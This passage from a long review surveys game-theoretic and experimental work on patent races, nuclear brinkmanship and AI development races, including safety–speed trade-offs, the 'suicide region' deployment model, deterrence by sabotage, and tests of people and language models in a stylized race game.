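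Followers may have kept going partly because it was cheap. At the experiment's exchange rate, a step cost five Canadian cents and the prize was worth five dollars, so a step paid for itself if it raised the chance of winning by one percentage point. A player who doubted that the leader would respond correctly had little to lose by trying. Followers' average effort also fell somewhat with experience, dropping in the second half from 1.10 to 0.95 in sessions that began with long races and from 0.97 to 0.59 in sessions that began with short races.

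Other experiments that Kassab and Xie review fit this reading. In repeated patent races that Breitmoser and colleagues ran in 2010, players responded less sharply to costs and prizes than the standard equilibrium requires. A model in which people make costly mistakes less often than minor ones described their behavior much better. In an experiment that Aghion and colleagues published in 2018, stronger competition led level players to invest more and laggards to invest less, so laggards can be discouraged without leaving the race.

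People can give up at the right time in some contests. In *War of Attrition* (2010), Oprea, Wilson and Zillante studied 3,800 laboratory contests in which firms in an overcrowded market each wanted the others to leave. The less efficient firms tended to leave first, at close to the predicted times. But players in such a contest can see their losses grow, whereas the follower in the 1983 model has to quit before it has lost anything.

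Evidence from industry also counts against the prediction that firms quickly give up when they fall behind. According to Doraszelski, Lerner found in 1997 that disk drive makers trailing the industry leader were more likely to innovate than the leader was. Khanna found in 1995 that makers of high-end computers tried to catch up after falling behind the technological frontier. Both findings fit a race in which followers work harder, but fit poorly with one that ends when somebody takes the lead.

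These studies are weaker tests than they appear, though. A disk-drive maker competes in one product generation after another, so losing one race does not leave it with nothing, and what it learns may help in the next. Firms that gave up may also have left the industry, in which case the remaining laggards are those with the most reason to keep competing. Doraszelski likewise notes that such studies suggest repeated contests and product-market competition are important, which a model of a single race leaves out.

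### Do rivals commit early?

The other main prediction is that fear of preemption makes players act before they would like to. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) tested this in *Preemption Games* with an investment whose value drifted upward at random and could vanish at any moment. The first person to invest received the current value minus a private cost, and the others received nothing. Each person's cost was a random number between 50 and 80.

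The 72 participants first played alone for ten rounds and then in groups of three for 25 rounds, for a total of 600 three-person markets. The value rose or fell by 3% five times a second. Anderson and colleagues used two settings for the value's growth and its risk of disappearing. A person playing alone should wait until the value is about 1.5 times the cost in one setting and about 1.8 times in the other.

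Competition should lower these thresholds sharply. With two rivals, a person with cost C should invest at a value no higher than

(2C + 80) / 3.

Someone with a cost of 50 should therefore invest at 60 or slightly less, instead of waiting for 75 or 90. Under competition, the two settings should make almost no difference, because a rival is likely to act long before the opportunity to invest disappears.

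Behaviour followed the theory on all the main points. People invested at much lower values when they had rivals. The settings had a large effect on people playing alone but no significant effect in competition. The person with the lowest cost usually got the investment. The exact strategies fitted less well. The theory predicts that people with higher costs will accept smaller profits, but many seem to have aimed for roughly the same profit whatever their cost. This simpler rule reduced their earnings very little, and they earned close to the predicted amount.

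The prediction that players commit early has held up better in laboratory experiments than the prediction that followers give up. A player who invests early needs only to worry that someone else is about to do so and to have a rough idea of how soon, whereas a follower who quits at the start has to work out the rest of the race and trust that the leader has done the same.

The experiment supports the idea that preemption makes people move early, but it did not test the stronger 1985 claim that competition fully equalizes rents, leaving the first mover no better off than the follower. Rivals in the experiment had different, hidden costs, so the winner could expect a profit, and a person who missed the investment could not follow later.

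## Brinkmanship: pressing a rival with a shared risk, from 1960 to AI

In brinkmanship, unlike preemption, the prize goes to whoever gives up last, and holding on risks a disaster for both sides. The theory comes from nuclear strategy. If two countries can each destroy the other even after being attacked, neither can credibly threaten to start a war on purpose. Subgame perfection rules out such a threat, just as it rules out the threat to refuse $1 in Osborne's game.

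Schelling (1980) found a way around this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A player who would never choose the disaster can still choose to risk it. Suppose one of two people in a boat says, "Row, or I'll drown us both." The other has no reason to believe it. But if the first rocks the boat so hard that it might tip over, the other has a good reason to row. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

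The chance must be outside the player's control. If a country says only that it may retaliate, it still controls the decision, and its rival can guess what it will decide. Schelling therefore pictured the brink of war as a curved slope rather than the edge of a cliff. The slope gets steeper further down, and nobody knows where a climber will slip. A climber can frighten a companion on the same rope by taking a few steps down.

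A threat can be too large as well as too small. Suppose that a rival gets 1 by defying a demand, 0 by complying and −X if disaster follows. A probability π of disaster is enough to deter it if

π > 1 / (1 + X),

so with X = 9 the risk must be just over 10%. Let the player making the threat get 1 if the rival complies, 0 if the rival defies it safely and −20 in a disaster. There is also a one in ten chance that the rival will defy any threat, perhaps because it misunderstood. Threatening certain disaster is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening a 10% risk is worth about 0.7.

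These figures apply to a threat to punish a rival if it acts. To make a rival do something, a player often has to create the danger at once and keep it going until the rival complies. A risk of 1% a week adds up to 9.6% over ten weeks. Surviving those weeks doesn't show that the risk was small, since a player can also survive a large risk by luck.

### The largest acceptable risk

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's account into formal games. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) models a crisis as bargaining in which, at each turn, a state either yields or raises the risk without knowing how much risk its rival would accept. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) presents a simpler version, in which the risk builds up as the crisis continues and each state decides only how long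 to hold on.

In both versions, a state's "resolve" is the largest risk of disaster it would run if it were sure to win by running it. Running a risk r is worthwhile if (1 − r) × win + r × disaster is at least as good as yielding, so the largest acceptable risk is

(win − yield) / (win − disaster).

Suppose the first player gets 10 from winning, 0 from yielding and −90 from disaster. Its limit is 10/100, or 10%. The second player gets 5, 0 and −95, so its limit is 5/100, or 5%.

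If both players know these limits, the second yields at once and neither runs any risk. The first player would hold on past 5%, so the second cannot win and would only endanger itself by trying. The players don't need to know the exact figures, as long as both know whose limit is higher. The weaker player in Harris and Vickers's race also gives up at the start because it can foresee that it would lose.

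Suppose that each player is equally likely to have either set of payoffs and knows only its own. Holding on a little longer is worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to yield in that time. For a player with the 5% limit, the rival must be 19 times as likely to yield as disaster is to strike, because the player would lose 95 in a disaster and gain 5 by winning. For a player with the 10% limit, the rival need only be nine times as likely to yield.

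Solving this case by Powell's method, assuming both players use the same strategy, gives a real chance of disaster. A player with the 5% limit yields at a random point before the accumulated risk reaches 3.6%, and a player with the 10% limit holds on at least until then. The two players who ran no risk when they knew each other's limits now face a 1.6% chance of disaster. If both have the 10% limit, the chance is 8.7%, because each keeps hoping that the other has the lower limit. The average over all pairings is 3.2%.

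States in Powell's model usually stop well short of their limits. In one of his examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's limit is 10% or less. By his formulas, a state whose own limit is 10% yields when the accumulated risk reaches about 2.5%, and it runs a risk of about 1.5% on average. It yields early because its limit is the risk it would accept for certain victory, and holding on only somewhat improves its chance of winning.

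A reputation for resolve can also help a state hold on longer, because its rival is likely to yield sooner. The state may then outlast an opponent whose limit is higher. In the 1988 game, Powell found that a higher limit could even make a state less likely to win. He also found that reducing misperception could make a crisis less stable, so better information doesn't always bring the players closer to the peaceful case in which both know who would win.

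A partial defence against the disaster can make it more likely. If a defence halved the second player's loss in a disaster, from 95 to 47.5, that player's limit would rise from 5% to 9.5%. A contest that the first player would clearly have won would become almost even, and any doubt about the limits might lead both players to hold on. Powell applied this argument to American missile defence against a small but highly resolute nuclear state. In his calculations, the defence had to be almost flawless before it made a nuclear attack less likely than with no defence.

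### When the danger grows faster

Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, showed that the risk players run in equilibrium does not depend on how quickly the danger builds up, because they yield sooner when it builds faster. In the example with hidden limits, a player with the 5% limit will have yielded by the fourth day if the risk is 1% a day, and by the second day if it is 2% a day, so the chance of disaster is the same in both cases.

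This works only if players can stop at whatever level of risk they like. If the smallest available step carried a 20% chance of disaster, neither player in the example would take it, even to be sure of winning. Schelling illustrated this with a driver whose passenger pulls out a gun. The driver speeds up and refuses to slow down until the passenger throws the gun out the window. This can work because the danger rises with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the driver could make no threat the passenger would believe.

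Players also need some control over the risk they create. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'*, argue that both sides lost that control in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the standard example of brinkmanship. In a later version of the paper, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) put numbers into their model and concluded that the crisis came very close to the brink. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading officials thought war could come without either side deliberately choosing it, and accepted some risk of that.

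Whether great wars start this way is still disputed. In RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among specialists in international security, one contributor points out that brinkmanship depends on a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If leaders always controlled the final decision to go to war, a risky move would put no more pressure on a rival than a verbal threat.

### Why a patent race is not brinkmanship

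The patent-race papers are not brinkmanship models. Their firms can waste money or lose the prize, but they face no shared disaster, and no firm creates one to make its rival yield. Fudenberg and Tirole's timing game comes closest, because both firms suffer if they adopt at the same moment by mistake, but neither uses that danger to press the other to wait.

The two games also differ in timing. A firm in the timing game moves sooner if its rival is about to move, whereas a player in brinkmanship holds out if its rival is about to yield. Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the players bid risk instead of money. The player willing to accept more risk wins, but the crisis ends when the other yields, so both run only the risk that the loser was willing to accept. In the patent auction without refunds, by contrast, each firm pays its own bid.

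Preemption and brinkmanship can overlap only when racing itself creates a shared danger. If hurried work makes an accident more likely, and the accident would harm every competitor, another month of work brings a developer closer to the prize but also adds to the shared risk. Each developer may wait in the hope that the other will stop first, a situation Fudenberg and Koh analyse in their 2026 paper. But this is brinkmanship in Schelling's sense only if a developer uses the danger to push its rival out of the race.

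### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, explicitly model their proposal on nuclear deterrence. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state trying to build it first endangers its rivals whether or not it succeeds. The state may lose control of the system, which would threaten everyone, or keep control and dominate the other states. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish.

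Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that expects its rivals to disable its project has little reason to rush for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this standoff, because large AI projects are hard to protect and rivals have many ways to interfere with them, from covert action to open attack.

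A state might deliberately sabotage a rival's project because it prefers the consequences to the rival's success, so this threat, unlike Schelling's, does not need to leave the decision to chance. Chance enters afterwards, since the victim may retaliate and neither side can be sure where the conflict will stop. The proposal also creates a preemption problem, because sabotage has to come before the project succeeds and a state that fears being too late may strike early.

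Brinkmanship theory is more directly useful for the other danger, that a state keeps racing despite a risk of losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a risk of 10% or more if the alternative were to fall behind. Powell's ratio shows how this could happen. Suppose the first player in the earlier example would get −80 from yielding instead of 0, because it thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as disaster. The largest risk it would accept rises from 10% to 90%, although winning is worth no more than before. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three in a million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. By Powell's ratio, someone with that limit treats disaster as more than 300,000 times as bad as giving up the test.

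Deterrence by sabotage requires states to see what their rivals are doing. As in the 1983 race with a delay, rivals can't deter a project that can finish before they notice it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which AI systems take over AI research and make ten years of progress in one, so that a rival that notices a month late has missed ten months of progress at the old pace. They propose inspections as well as espionage, and argue that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to admit inspectors. AI systems might eventually inspect sites and report only whether each was keeping to the agreed limits, though Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative.

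States also have to decide what would justify sabotage. Schelling warned that an aggressor can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a dangerous response, and AI capabilities can grow in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services and to make clear in advance how they would respond at each stage. They do not say exactly where to draw the line, and they list setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems that have no purely technical solution. Even a clear threshold would not solve Powell's problem, because a state can know where the line is and still doubt that its rival would risk a war to enforce it.

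*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing and treats the slowdown on both sides as an advantage, but its main concern is that sabotage could escalate into military conflict. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. The driver with the armed passenger would have the same difficulty if the car were safe at every speed below the one certain to crash it.

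Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this danger. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also favour sabotage that stops short of physical attack, and joint off-switches that would let states halt a project together. But a state that fears sabotage has a reason to protect its project, so the agreement would have to survive the same distrust that makes the threat necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for verification, and do not expect it to last for decades. According to *Against racing to AGI*, deterrence would slow AI development rather than stop it permanently.

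## 2016 to 2024: The first formal models of an AI race

In the patent-race models, a firm that hurries spends more money, but its invention works just as well. The first formal models of AI races added the possibility that hurrying makes the winning system dangerous. Developers can then compete by sacrificing safety as well as by spending more.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a model that several later papers build on. It came out in 2013 as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

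Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − η if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call η "enmity". A team with η = 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with η = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to µ, which determines how much cutting corners helps. Giving up all safety gains a team one point, which is a lot if µ is 1 and little if µ is 10.

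When two teams compete with η = 1 and µ = 2, and each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability in equilibrium. A team with a capability of 1 therefore chooses 0.5 and scores 0.5. It beats any rival with a capability below 1, which gives it a 50% chance of winning. If it wins, its AI has a 50% chance of working, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Cutting its safety to 0.4 would raise its chance of winning to 60% but reduce its payoff to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Raising its safety to 0.6 would reduce its chance of winning to 40% and also give a payoff of 0.24.

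The more capable team always wins this race. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and that the leader's is higher by Δ. To beat a leader with safety level s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η)s. The leader can therefore keep the follower from competing as long as its safety level is no higher than

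s = Δ / η,

or 1 if this is more than 1. With η = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 42%.

The leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead, much as the incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's patent auction spends just enough money to keep the challenger out. As in a patent race, there is a single prize, and the rivalry is fiercest when the players are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on the patent-race papers, cites the model for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

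### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, they both choose a safety level of µ/(2η), or 1 if this is more than 1. In the example, both are completely safe. Giving up 0.1 of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by only about five percentage points, too little to make up for the added risk of disaster. The formulas for two teams give these chances of disaster:

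| Enmity η | Capability range µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases the more the teams know. The first two rows fit this conclusion. When a team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When each team knows both capabilities, the leader takes large risks whenever the gap is small, even if both teams are highly capable. When capabilities vary widely, two weak teams are much rarer than two closely matched teams.

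The last row is an exception, discussed in the body of the paper. When enmity is lower, a follower that knows it is behind is more willing to let the leader win, so the leader can be fairly safe even with a modest lead. Keeping capabilities secret would then make the race more dangerous.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. In the second row, if each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

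In all these cases, the highest score wins with certainty. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, gave luck a role. If k₁ and k₂ are the two rivals' scores, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / [e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)],

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose two rivals are level and one gives up 0.1 of safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% if m is 10, but only to 55% if m is 2. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one in the earlier model.

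Revealing capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they discover they are close. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the second effect is stronger when m is above about 6, so secrecy is safer above that value and openness is safer below it. Luck makes the most difference to rivals that know they are level, because they would otherwise gain the most from cutting safety. As luck becomes more important, weak rivals that know only their own capability become careful much more slowly than level rivals do.

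History offers examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. Openness might have prevented that rush. But the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which everybody could see, led the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues use such cases to illustrate their model, but they can't show which effect is usually stronger.

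They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. If both rivals test dangerous systems, each one's caution sets back only itself in the race but reduces the risk to both. Suppose neither rival knows its own or the other's capability, each considers losing as bad as a disaster, and the two safety levels affect the risk equally. Each rival then chooses at most half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's mattered, unless the race is mild enough that it would have chosen full safety in that case.

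### What a one-shot race leaves out

In these models, each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing the other's choice. Even a team that knows its rival's capability cannot watch the rival cut corners and respond. Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions about observing rivals and coordinating over time do not arise in a static race. A team cannot offer to stay safe for as long as its rival does, and nobody can check whether a rival has stopped. Models from 2026 study that kind of checking.

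The follower in Armstrong and colleagues' race also cannot drop out. It remains a threat without spending anything, so the leader can never be safer than its lead allows. In the 1983 race with a delay, by contrast, the leader slows down once the follower has quit.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) kept the basic trade-off but gave firms limited resources to divide between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

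### Waiting to learn about a risky technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reintroduces timing by letting two rival states choose whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up one level. It may deploy any version up to its current level. The most advanced version available is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that hits both states. A version one level below is safer because the state understands it better. A state on the third level can deploy without risk, and it is certain to win if its rival has not also reached that level.

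In this race, a follower can be more dangerous than two evenly matched competitors. Suppose the follower is on the first level and the leader on the second, and each has a 25% chance per period of moving up. If both wait until one has mastered the technology, the follower wins 21% of the time. With payoffs of 0 for winning, −0.6 for losing and −1 for a disaster, waiting is worth −0.47 to the follower. Suppose deploying once gives it a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise changes nothing. Deploying is then worth −0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.47) = −0.44, so the follower deploys. If the payoff for losing were −0.3, waiting would be worth −0.24 and deploying −0.32, so the follower would wait.

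Once the follower catches up, it has an even chance of winning and can deploy the same version more safely. In the main examples of Stafford and colleagues, the risk of disaster from a version one level below a state's knowledge is just 5%. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, the opposite of what the one-shot models suggest. This holds only if enmity is high and the follower has a realistic chance of winning. Otherwise the follower gives up, as it does in many patent races, and the danger rises if it catches up.

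Making the technology safer can also make disaster more likely. In an example where the penalty for losing is 0.3, both states always deploy their most advanced version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. If that risk is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever deploys it. A safety improvement that cuts the risk per deployment from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Larger improvements eventually make the race safer again.

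The comparison assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several. If they were already deploying recklessly at 21%, the same improvement would help.

### When regulation would help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when developers would act safely without being forced to. In its model, unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones but have a probability p of losing everything in a setback. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than work out an equilibrium.

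In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any profit along the way. If the prize is worth 100 per round of work to a safe developer, with v = 1.5 and p = 0.6, two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and expects 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60, while the safe one gets nothing. Two unsafe developers expect 30 each. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

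In general, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p > 1 − 1/v. But copying favours safety only if p > 1 − 1/(3v), because a safe developer gets nothing when it meets an unsafe one. Regulation that enforces safety therefore helps the developers if

1 − 1/v < p < 1 − 1/(3v).

With v = 1.5, this means a setback risk between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose to act safely without regulation. Below 33%, the gain from speed outweighs the risk for developers, so enforcing safety lowers their payoff. With more than two developers, the upper limit rises because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

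The developers in this model can respond to each other, unlike those in the one-shot models. One strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. This strategy doesn't change the limits in a short race, because a developer that responds one round late never catches up. Similarly, the information lag in the 1983 race gave a follower its only chance.

In very long races, profits along the way matter more than the prize, and the problem can reverse, with developers staying safe even when the risk is so low that they would earn more on average by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that governments might sometimes have to encourage risk-taking. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, and their conclusion would not hold if a setback did enough harm to people outside the race.

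### People and language models in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this model into an online game. They recruited 471 people, 340 of whom completed the experiment. In each round, each member of a pair chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

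A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. On average, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% at both 60% and 90%. The data supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made in advance: that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

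The high rate of unsafe play does not necessarily mean that people ignored the risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, playing unsafe once wins the whole prize and carries a risk of only 10%, even in the group with the highest maximum risk. This strategy is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize. But if both players are unsafe in every round, each can expect only about seven points.

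People mostly responded to each other. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had been safe, those who were further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, being further behind was instead associated with a lower estimated chance of choosing unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people behave when a disaster would hit both.

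*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven language models and 340 people played the first five rounds of the same game. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The models also played more uniformly than people did. A clustering program sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two.

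These rates may be a poor measure of how cautious the models are, because a model can make a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 questions, but only on one small model that was not among the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%.

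The models' responses to falling behind also depended on the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose unsafe development less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading (63%).

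## 2025 and 2026: Deploying first when a disaster would hit everyone

In Weeds's patent race, a prize of very uncertain value can lead both rivals to wait. The value of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, is also very uncertain, yet the United States and China are both speeding up their investment in it. *The Suicide Region* (Tan 2025) explains this with a preemption model in which a disaster would hit both states. In the model, the size of the disaster does not affect whether a state would rather lead than follow. Tan concludes that competition forces states to deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by doing so. That conclusion also requires assuming that each state expects the other to deploy.

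### Why the size of the disaster drops out

Two states can each deploy AGI at a cost I, and the first deployment ends the game. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A safe system is worth V, which fluctuates at random, and the follower gets a share S of it. An unsafe system costs each state D, no matter which of them deployed it. The leader and the follower therefore expect

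L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both lines contain the same loss, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when they are set equal. Leading beats following once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π],

however large D is. A state cannot escape the disaster by letting its rival go first, so the disaster gives it no reason to prefer following.

The leader makes a profit only if L is above zero, which requires V to exceed

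[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system has an even chance of being safe, and each state loses 100 in a disaster. A state then expects to do better by deploying first than by letting its rival do so if AGI is worth more than 20, but it expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a state there expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if its rival deploys first.

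With S = 0, the second threshold exceeds the first by (1 − π)D/π, so the region widens as the disaster gets worse. If D doubles to 200, the first threshold stays at 20 and the second rises to 220. Safety research narrows the region by raising π. At π = 0.9 and D = 100, the thresholds are about 11 and 22.

A state may also believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. It then has another reason to lead, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", and with S = 0 its preemption threshold falls to

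[I − D(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self.

If a state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has 45%, its threshold falls from 20 to 10. If D then doubles, the threshold falls to zero, and the state would rather lead even if AGI were worth nothing. In this case, fear of disaster speeds up the race. Both states can reason this way, although at most one can be right about having the safer system.

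Tan infers that a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten people but not to ruin the world, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. This holds if the accident changes only what people believe about D. But an accident may also convince both states that their systems are less safe than they thought. That would lower their estimate of π, which does not cancel out of the preemption threshold. If the estimate fell from 50% to 15%, the threshold would rise from 20 to 67.

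### Making the leader pay or share

One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is to make the leader liable for an unsafe system. A penalty P that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out, and with S = 0 it raises the preemption threshold to [I + (1 − π)P]/π. In a May 2026 revision, Tan compares this with the threshold for a planner who counts both states' losses. In the example, the planner would wait until AGI was worth 220, and a competing state would wait as long if the penalty were 2D, or 200.

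Tan acknowledges that no state or company could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and sees the rule as more useful for disasters that people would survive. Nobody could collect after the worst disasters, so the state would have to deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The state would then lose the deposit even if the system turned out to be safe, whereas under Tan's formula, it would pay the penalty only if the system were unsafe. If the state were certain to forfeit the deposit, a deposit of 100 would have the same effect in the example as a penalty of 200 under Tan's formula.

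The other remedy is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause" that redistributes the profits from AGI. The follower's share must be at least

(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

which is about 45% in the example. At 50%, the preemption threshold becomes infinite. Tan sees a share above the minimum as a useful safety margin, since nobody knows the true values of D and π. But with equal shares, the leader always ends up worse off than the follower by the cost of deployment, even if AGI is perfectly safe. The race then becomes a war of attrition in which each state waits for the other to pay.

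### What happens if both states wait

Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike keeps the status quo, worth zero, so striking is profitable only if victory is worth more than [I + (1 − π)D]/π, where π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. This threshold rises with D. With the same figures, it is 120, which is also the threshold at which deploying AGI becomes profitable. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws the same contrast and concludes that mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone in an AGI race.

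But in the nuclear formula, waiting means that nobody strikes, while in the AGI formula it means that the rival has already deployed. A state that waits while its enemy launches a nuclear attack also fares badly, and the status quo also survives in the AGI race as long as neither state deploys.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that the two situations have the same structure. In its nuclear example, each side gets 0 if both refrain. A side that strikes gets −2 if the other refrains and −4 if the other also strikes. A side that refrains while the other strikes gets −5. Each side therefore does best to refrain if it expects the other to refrain, and to strike if it expects the other to strike.

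Tan's payoffs produce the same pattern. Suppose AGI is worth 50 in the earlier example, a value inside the suicide region. Deploying first is worth 25 − 50 − 10 = −35 and following is worth −50, but each state gets 0 if neither deploys. If both deploy at once, assume each bears the full cost and has an even chance of being first.

| A state's choice | Rival deploys | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −47.5 | −35 |
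| Wait | −50 | 0 |

Deploying is the better choice only if the rival will deploy. If the rival will wait, waiting is better by 35. Throughout the suicide region, leading is better than following but worse than mutual waiting, so the payoffs as written describe a coordination problem in which neither state is forced to deploy.

The expected loss from a disaster cancels out only when a state compares leading with following. It counts in full when the state compares leading with mutual waiting, because deploying creates a risk that would not otherwise exist. If D rises to 200, deploying against a waiting rival is worth −85 instead of −35, while mutual waiting is still worth 0.

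Fear of domination would make a state quicker to deploy if it distrusted its rival, but a state that was sure its rival would wait would still prefer to wait. In Tan's formula, a follower loses nothing when its rival's AGI works. If it lost 100, following would be worth −100 instead of −50.

Tan rules out mutual waiting, arguing that the race is already under way and that a state that waits should therefore expect its rival to move first. As evidence, Tan cites rising investment, American controls on chip exports and the closure of an OpenAI safety team in 2024. But states would also invest heavily if they could coordinate and had failed to do so. And a state may develop AGI quickly without being willing to deploy it at an expected loss.

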